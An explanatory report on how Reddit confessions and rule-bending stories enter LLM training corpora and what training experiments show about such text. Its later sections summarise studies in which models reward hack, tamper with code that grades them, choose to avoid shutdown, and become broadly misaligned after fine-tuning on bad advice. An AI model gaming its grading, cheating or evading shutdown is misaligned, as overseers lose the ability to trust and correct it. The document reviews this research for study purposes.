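- comments whose upvotes exceeded their downvotes by fewer than three
- anything that the author had deleted, a moderator had removed or the author had marked as suitable only for over-18s
- everything from 26,123 subreddits that were banned or contained a lot of sexual or otherwise adult material

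The length rule favours long stories. Dolma would drop the invented confession about adding fifteen dollars to every client dinner, which has fewer than 120 characters. It would also drop the invented r/AmItheAsshole post about the same kind of padding, which has about 360 characters and is just under the minimum.

Length matters even without a cut-off, because a model trains on tokens, not posts. In the earlier made-up example, a forum ended up with three posts about minor padding and five about imaginary trips. Suppose the padding posts have 40, 60 and 120 words, and the trip posts have 300 each.

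| Stage | Minor padding | Imaginary trips | Share about trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who did it | 30,000 | 300 | 1% |
| Posts | 3 | 5 | 62.5% |
| Words posted | 220 | 1,500 | 87% |
| Words left after the length rule | 120 | 1,500 | 93% |

The biggest distortion still comes from what people choose to post, which skews the record towards acts that make good stories. The length of the posts and the length rule then skew it further.

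The rules about adult material could remove whole boards. Soldaini and colleagues blocked any subreddit with more than 10% of its posts tagged "not safe for work", Reddit's label for sexual or disturbing content. Sex is one of the most common topics on r/confession, so a confession board might well exceed that limit. If it did, Dolma would lose the board's stories of petty theft as well as those about affairs, and the estimate for that board would drop to zero. The list of blocked subreddits is public, so researchers can check any board. The list also merges several records of banned subreddits, so r/shoplifting is probably missing from Dolma.

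Dolma leaves out deleted and moderated posts, and Guo and Caine found that moderators were more likely to remove content from throwaway accounts. If the same is true of confession boards, Dolma underrepresents the people who took the most trouble to hide who they were.

The rules for comments are stricter, and they affect the judgments more than the stories. A comment that says only "YTA" is far too short to be included, and so is a poster's brief admission, in reply to a question, that they had done the same thing before. Long comments can stay if readers liked them. A poster's long, downvoted arguments with critics are filtered out, which removes some of the least popular excuses.

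Soldaini and colleagues also had to decide whether to keep each conversation together, so they trained models with 1.2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on three versions of the Reddit text. In the first, every post and comment was a separate document. In the second, the comments from a thread formed a dialogue, with the opening post kept apart. In the third, the post and all its comments formed a single document. Models trained on the first version did best on the researchers' tests, so Dolma uses it. The researchers suspected that the artificial formatting of the joined threads made the other models perform worse.

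Dolma stores a confession and each of its replies as separate documents. A model may learn how people describe padding a claim and how people scold someone for dishonesty, but it gets less help in connecting the two. Someone reading r/AmItheAsshole text in Dolma mostly wouldn't see which acts the forum condemned.

### What quality filters keep

A quality filter is a program that scores web pages and keeps those with high scores for training. The selection depends on the examples and instructions its developers used. Soldaini and colleagues dislike the term because the filters select text by criteria they call "inherently ideological".

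Wettig and colleagues compared two widely used filters on their 200-billion-token sample. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value by imitating a larger language model's ratings. The DCLM filter scores pages by how closely they resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. For each filter, the researchers kept the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens, or 15% of the sample.

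| Category | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Social life | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| Knowledge articles, such as Wikipedia's | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Forum pages about social life (estimate) | 0.44% | 0.07% | 0.66% |

The last row again multiplies the topic's share by that of the two forum formats. By this estimate, the share of such pages is nine times as large in a corpus filtered with DCLM as in one filtered with FineWeb-Edu. FineWeb-Edu would keep about 2.5% of the original forum text about social life, and DCLM about 23%. These figures are less certain than the unfiltered estimate because each filter selects individual pages and could keep unusually many or few that combine this topic with these formats.

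FineWeb-Edu's preference is easy to understand, since a confession about expenses has little educational value. DCLM may favor forums partly because of its training. Its examples of good text include chatbot conversations and ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A filter trained on popular Reddit answers could be expected to select more forum text. But these explanations are very different from confessions, and the share of social-life pages fell slightly under DCLM while the share of forum pages rose.

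Both filters also cut legal notices, such as terms of service, from 0.6% of the text to 0.2% or less, so they remove some of the rules as well as some of the stories about breaking them.

Developers usually choose a filter by training models on the filtered text and testing them, so the choice of test affects how much forum text remains. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on different mixtures of text to predict the best mixture for each of two tests. MMLU consists of exam questions on academic and professional subjects, while HellaSwag requires a model to choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. Text about social life made up 0.1% of the best mixture for MMLU and 6.1% of the best mixture for HellaSwag. A developer who cared only about exam questions would therefore have reason to remove nearly everything people write about their families and friends.

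Neither test measures whether a model understands how people bend rules. If forum text helps with that, developers who choose data by its effect on tests like these could remove the text without noticing the loss.

Simpler rules can also affect informal writing. Dolma drops paragraphs from its web pages if they don't end in punctuation, a rule that marked 22.7% of characters for removal. Most of that text was probably menus, headings and other page elements, but the rule could also remove paragraphs from a confession written without full stops.

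### Reddit rewritten as flashcards

Olmo 3 is a more recent family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its main pretraining mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% come from Common Crawl web pages and 13.6% from academic PDFs (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The rest come from code, mathematics, scientific papers and encyclopedias. Unlike Dolma, the mix has no separate Reddit source.

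Some Reddit pages may still have entered the data through Common Crawl. The crawls used for Olmo 3 run from 2013 to the end of 2024, and Reddit was open to most crawlers for much of that time. The list of sources doesn't show whether this happened, but the developers released the data, so researchers could search it for pages from reddit.com.

Ettinger and colleagues sorted the crawled pages, including any from forums, by topic and by the score from their own quality filter, whose examples of good text again included ELI5. They trained many small models to find a good balance of topics, and the result strongly favoured science, mathematics and software. Within each topic, they dropped the lowest-scoring pages and repeated the highest-scoring ones. In one of their examples, they drop the bottom 40% and include the top 5% seven times. A humour site's tidy retelling of a Reddit story could therefore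 appear several times in the training text while the original post is left out.

Reddit does appear by name in the next stage, midtraining, when the developers trained the model on another 100 billion tokens of selected text. Of these, 5.9 billion came from a dataset called Reddit-to-Flashcards. The developers picked subreddits that they considered academically relevant, then had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, turn posts and their comments into multiple-choice questions in seven formats. The average item has fewer than 60 tokens, which is much shorter than a typical confession.

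In a smaller trial, the developers compared a 10-billion-token mix that was half flashcards with one made only of web pages. The flashcards raised the score on MMLU by 3 points. That is a good reason to include them, and it also shows that at this stage the developers wanted knowledge from Reddit that would help a model answer questions.

Confession boards probably didn't count as academically relevant. Even if a few confessions were included, the rewriting would remove most of what makes them interesting. Suppose someone asks an accounting forum whether adding $18 to a dinner claim is fraud, and mentions that they have done it for two years because they don't get paid for their evenings. The post might become a flashcard question about the correct term for claiming more than one has spent, with four possible answers. That would keep the definition but probably leave out the two years, the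 unpaid evenings and the writer's uncertainty about whether it was wrong.

The flashcards make up about 0.1% of the base model's training text. However, developers often save their best data for last, and Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that models memorise text most strongly near the end of training. The flashcards' share of tokens may therefore understate their influence, and the same would be true of any forum text added late in training.

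### Access to Reddit since 2023

Dolma's Reddit text ends in March 2023, just before Reddit made its data harder to collect. Reddit cut off Pushshift's access that May and began charging heavy users of its data interface in July. In mid-2024 it changed its robots.txt file, which tells web crawlers which pages they may visit, to disallow most crawlers that had no agreement with the company. Common Crawl follows robots.txt, so its later collections should have few new Reddit pages. In August 2025 Reddit also began to restrict the Internet Archive, whose saved copies offered another way to get the text.

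Companies can still pay for access, as Google and OpenAI do. Reddit has sued others that it accuses of taking the text without paying. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company's crawlers had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Anthropic disputed the claims. In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, and three companies that collect web data. Reddit alleged that they had got around its restrictions by copying its text from Google's search results. As evidence, it said it had published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that the post's contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours.

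These are one side's allegations, and the Perplexity case concerns search answers as much as training. But if the test post worked as Reddit described, blocking crawlers doesn't stop AI companies from getting the text elsewhere.

Because of the restrictions, the open corpora available to researchers contain Reddit text only up to early 2023, almost all of it written by people. Newer text goes mainly to companies with a licence and includes text posted by chatbots. The open corpora are therefore a better source for how people describe bending rules, but they don't cover recent kinds of rule-bending, such as using a chatbot to forge a receipt.

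### Copies on other sites

Blocking reddit.com doesn't keep its stories out of a corpus, because they are also retold elsewhere. Listverse, Pleated Jeans and GOOD have retold posts from r/MaliciousCompliance, and podcasts read them aloud. In the categories used by Wettig and colleagues, a retelling could be a listicle (3.1% of the sample), a news article (9.0%), a blog post or an audio transcript (2.5%). The DCLM filter doubles the share of transcripts to 5.1%. The figure for comment sections therefore excludes some of the text that began on a forum, and nobody has estimated how much.

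Retellings come from the most popular posts, so they add copies of stories already over-represented. Developers remove many duplicates, but their methods catch copies better than paraphrases. Dolma removes only exact duplicates from its Reddit portion. A narrator who changes the company and the amount of money, as some do to avoid detection, would get past that check.

Olmo 3's developers went further. They removed exact copies, then nearly identical pages, and finally repeated passages of 500 bytes (about 100 words) or more, always keeping at least one copy. This reduced 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion. A long Reddit post quoted on ten humour sites should therefore survive about once, though versions of the same story that different people wrote in their own words could all stay.

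Ten paraphrases of one spectacular fraud affect a model's training much as ten separate frauds would. Removing duplicates reduces this overcounting but doesn't eliminate it, and repeating high-scoring pages up to seven times can reintroduce some of it.

### Closed models

The estimates so far come from open corpora, but the most widely used models don't train on those alone. Soldaini and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their training data, not even its size.

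A licence shows that a company can get Reddit's text, but not how the company uses it. The company might train on every post, keep only the technical forums, rewrite everything as questions, or use the text mainly to answer searches. It might also exclude confession boards because of their sexual content, as Dolma's rules may have done.

A developer with a licence to Reddit's data could train on anything from none of it to all of it. Reddit held over 23 billion posts and comments in the third quarter of 2025. If they average 40 tokens each, which is a guess, they contain about 920 billion tokens, at least ten times as many as Dolma's Reddit portion. A developer that used them all would train on far more short comments, jokes and one-line verdicts than Dolma contains. It would also have the brief confessions that Dolma dropped, and could keep each one together with its replies.

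Outsiders have few ways to find out how much of this text is in a private corpus. Wettig and colleagues mention a method by Hayase and colleagues (2024) that infers the mix of text in such a corpus from the rules a model uses to split text into tokens. Those rules reflect which character sequences were common in the text used to create them, so the method is better suited to broad categories, such as languages or computer code, than to a source that supplies one token in 15,000. Asking a model to complete a famous Reddit post wouldn't settle the question either, because the model could have learned the post from a news article.

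## What training experiments show about text that describes rule-bending

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a language model on confessions, advice-forum posts or malicious compliance stories and then tests how often it bends rules. The closest experiments use abusive forum posts, documents about how AI systems behave, and bad advice. Their results are mixed, and seem to depend on how the text presents misconduct, how much of it developers add, and when they add it.

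### Models already trained on these forums

Researchers have trained some systems on text from these forums for other purposes. *VALUEGRAPH* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used about 9.7 million Reddit comments and 5 million Twitter posts. More than half of the Reddit comments came from a politics forum, while 477,353 (4.9%) came from a confession subreddit and 83,624 from r/AmItheAsshole.

ValueGraph turns each user's posts, and the replies that connect them, into a list of numbers that summarises the user. It doesn't write text or take actions. Another program scores the posts for ten moral themes, such as care and cheating, and training makes the summaries of users with similar scores more alike. Han and colleagues built the system to work out whether people support or oppose something and to detect automated Twitter accounts. On one set of Reddit discussions, it classified 63% of opinions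 correctly, compared with 60% for the best alternatives.

This is evidence that moral language helps a program classify users. It doesn't show what the confession comments contributed, because the researchers didn't report a version trained without them. It also can't show whether a chatbot trained on the comments would pad an expense claim.

Other researchers have trained models to judge posts. *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2022) trained BERT, an early language model, to predict the verdicts on r/AmItheAsshole posts, which it did correctly 62% of the time. *AITA Generating Moral Judgements of the Crowd with Reasoning* (2023) is about models that write such judgments. But a model that can recognise padding as wrong might still do it.

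### Three ways the text could affect a model

The simplest possibility is that a model imitates whatever is common in its training text. If most stories about client dinners end with a padded expense claim, a model continuing such a story will probably pad the claim too. Training on more of these stories should then produce more rule-bending.

A model may also learn what kind of person writes such posts, because distinguishing an employee who feels guilty from a con artist helps it predict the next word. Later training could make the model answer more like one of these characters, including in ways that the later training text never mentioned. A few examples that suggest a villain could then change the model's behavior more than thousands that suggest an ordinary person.

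Examples of misconduct in pretraining text may give a model a clearer internal representation of misconduct, which later training can suppress more precisely. If so, these examples could make the model behave worse after pretraining but better once all training is finished.

### Adding 4chan to pretraining

The best evidence for a clearer representation comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a constant amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board where abuse is common. They raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The table gives the toxicity of the models' output on one of two tests, on a scale from 0 to 100.

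| What the researchers did after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Told the model to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuned it on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Trained it to prefer the better of two answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from the pattern associated with toxic text while the model writes. Without any intervention, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it, as we would expect if models imitate their training text. But after every intervention in the table, the model trained on 4chan was less toxic than the other.

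Li and colleagues' explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has internal dimensions, so the concepts have to share. If each concept i has a direction v_i of length 1, its entanglement is

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

An entanglement score of 0 means a feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. For example, if the direction for "abusive" is almost the same as the one for "informal", steering a model away from abuse will also make it more formal. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and they became less so as the researchers added examples. Simple classifiers also detected toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of the Olmo-1B model that had trained on 4chan.

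With steering, toxicity rose again when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data. Strong steering also made the model trained with 4chan text noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

Like confession boards, 4chan consists of anonymous posts, nearly all of them written by people. But its 10% share of the training text is about 60 times the share of all the relevant forums combined, which a generous estimate puts at 0.16%. The tests also measured offensive wording, and a polite post about padding the expense claim for every client dinner for two years would score low on toxicity. The results therefore can't show whether training on such posts would make dishonesty easier to suppress.

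### Adding text about how AI systems behave

Two other experiments come closer to testing conduct. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the text, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice and behaved either well or badly. For another, they removed most discussion of AI from the text.

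They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions. One was what an AI's developers would want, and the other was misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own ends, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers held back another 1,503 to test whether the effects extended to scenarios the documents didn't cover.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
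|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples had a small effect, and only in the scenarios they covered, which looks like imitation of particular cases. The good examples also worked in new scenarios, which suggests the model had learned something more general about an AI assistant's character.

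All the models then went through the same later training. Afterwards, the model that had seen extra documents about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one pretrained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest the extra documents may have made the behaviour easier for later training to target, as in the 4chan experiment. But they found that some other ways of adding such documents led to a lasting increase in misaligned choices, so developers can't count on the benefit.

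In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, which is much the same as specification gaming and closer to rule-bending. They wrote one set of documents saying that Anthropic's model Claude often reward hacks and another saying that it never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it.

The largest pretrained model hacked in 4.7% of responses before this training. Training on the first set raised the rate to 9.1%, and training on the second instead lowered it to 3.5%. Haiku, a smaller model, started at 4.1% and went to 7.2% with the first set or 2.9% with the second. But one other model didn't hack more after the first set, and another didn't hack less after the second.

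Both sets of documents mentioned reward hacking about equally often, so the models weren't just responding to how often it came up. They seem to have learned the documents' claims about Claude. This fits the idea that models learn about a character, but it also fits the idea that they imitate whatever Claude does most often in the text.

Later, realistic training removed most of the worst effects, such as tampering with the code that graded the model's answers, but some smaller increases in reward hacking remained. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary and note that they used a large amount of text.

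Both experiments trained models on documents about AI systems and then tested how the models behaved as AI systems. A forum post about an employee's expense claims describes a person instead. A model could learn from the post that people pad claims, yet be no more likely to pad one itself when working as an assistant.

### Fine-tuning on bad advice

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. These are often questions paired with an assistant's answers, so the model learns directly how to behave as the assistant. It sometimes also learns behavior that isn't in the examples.

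Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong answers to questions in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. The models then gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. When asked how to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice included robbing a bank among its suggestions. Models trained on correct answers didn't show this effect.

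Imitation alone can't explain why models trained on car advice suggest bank robbery, because the advice doesn't mention it. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity, which they called a "toxic persona", that was more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. This is the best evidence that models learn which kind of author they are imitating. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also links the behaviour to a representation that exists before fine-tuning.

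Other experiments confirm that narrow training can have broad effects:

- In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to between 26.8% and 34.5% of prompts on other subjects.
- *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) trained Olmo 3 on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. The misaligned answers spread to everyday questions about relationships with other people, though at a lower rate than to questions about safety.
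- *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models to show antisocial traits such as Machiavellianism. They endorsed harmful acts in 44.3% of dilemmas where the major moral theories all reject the harm, compared with 22.3% before.

The experiment in *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to malicious compliance. The researchers trained models on conversations in which an assistant exploited the scoring of harmless tasks. The models then exploited the scoring of new tasks, and some also tried to evade shutdown or encouraged users to poison their husbands. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, only some of the models became broadly misaligned.

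That post also reports a different result. Two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, came to cheat often after being trained with rewards on coding tasks that they could cheat on. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, but neither model became generally malicious. A model can therefore learn to exploit rules without becoming villainous, just as most people who round up a taxi fare don't go on to commit serious crimes.

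### Human-written text is less potent

These training sets are mostly answers written by a language model, whereas forum posts are stories by people. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested whether human writing has the same effect. They searched a million web pages from an open corpus for those that most strongly activated the internal patterns behind misaligned answers. The strongest matches included blogs, opinion posts, pages about fictional villains and first-person accounts of abuse.

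They then fine-tuned models on up to 1,000 of these documents, pairing each with a question it might answer. For comparison, they had a language model use the same material to write new questions and answers. The table gives the results for Gemma 3, the largest model they tested.

| Fine-tuning text | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic bad advice in three subjects | 25% to 35% | 4% to 7% |
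| Synthetic answers based on the web pages | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| The web pages themselves, lightly cleaned | 4.6% | 32.1% |

Even the 4.6% isn't a clear sign of misalignment, because the same training left the model incoherent in almost a third of its answers. The subject matter had some effect, since synthetic answers based on random web pages produced only 4.0%. Vetter and colleagues couldn't tell whether the synthetic answers worked better because of their question-and-answer format or because a machine had phrased them.

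Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on text written by people. This made the models broadly misaligned only when they were slightly incoherent after fine-tuning or already slightly misaligned before it.

These results suggest that simply fine-tuning an assistant on forum posts wouldn't change its character much. They are weaker evidence about pretraining, where a model sees far more text and has no settled role to limit that text's influence. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports evidence that pretraining-style documents are especially effective at instilling lasting values, in that case compassion for animals. Vetter and colleagues also selected text about domination and villainy, which is very different from text about an $18 overclaim.

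### Regret, approval and recommendation

One person may confess with regret to padding claims, and another may recommend the same act as a loophole. No experiment seems to have compared training on these two kinds of text while holding the act constant, but several have varied how the training presents misconduct.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code with security flaws, and the model became misaligned on unrelated questions. When they presented the same code as serving an educational purpose, the effect was small. Because the code was the same in both cases, the result favours the explanation that the model learns what kind of person would write it, rather than just imitating it. Someone who writes flawed code for a security class is presumably not trying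 to harm anyone.

*Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) reports a similar result. Telling the model in one line of its instructions that reward hacking was acceptable reduced broader misalignment by 75 to 90%, even though it still hacked more than 99% of the time. The researchers suspect that models learn from pretraining to associate reward hacking with bad character, and that the instruction breaks this association.

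If they are right, a model trained on thousands of candid posts by otherwise decent people who pad their expenses might be less likely to treat a small exploit as something only a villain would do. It might also treat padding expenses as more normal, so the same posts could make serious offences less likely but small ones more likely.

In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. This didn't prevent emergent misalignment, so an explicit instruction during training may work where a large body of background text doesn't. However, the documents were synthetic, were about AI, and were added after the model had already learned to act as an assistant. Human stories in pretraining might have a different effect.

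There is even less evidence about regret. The good examples that Tice and colleagues used often showed an AI considering a bad action and then rejecting it, whereas a confessor has already done it, perhaps every month for two years. A model could learn from such a post that padding is wrong, that people do it anyway, or that an apology makes it acceptable.

Researchers could test this by writing up the same padded expense claims as regretful confessions, proud stories and instructions, then adding equal amounts of each to separate but otherwise identical training runs. They could have each model file expense claims and count how often it added a few dollars.

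### Whether a small share could matter

Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of text about badly behaved AI, or roughly 2 million for each scenario it covered. By the earlier rough estimate, confessions of ordinary rule-bending make up one token in 150,000, so a training run the size of theirs would contain about 3.7 million tokens of them, fewer than they used for two scenarios. Since all 5.5 billion tokens raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six percentage points, and only in the scenarios they covered, the effect of imitating those confessions is probably too small to measure.

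Mixing in other text can also weaken the effect of fine-tuning. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of each training set was bad advice and half was ordinary chat. Only one of six models became noticeably misaligned, at 18%. A forum's share of a pretraining corpus is far smaller than half.

Adding the text late in pretraining could make up for some of this. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, 500 million tokens added near the end had a larger effect on the base model than ten times as much text spread throughout pretraining.

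Rewriting the text as questions and answers could matter even more. Vetter and colleagues found that training on the original pages mostly made a model incoherent, but 1,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs were enough to make it give misaligned answers. A developer who turned posts from a system-gaming forum into helpful answers, with the assistant explaining how to claim for lunches nobody ate, would make much the same change. The model would then learn to recommend the trick itself, rather than being trained on an account of someone else using it.
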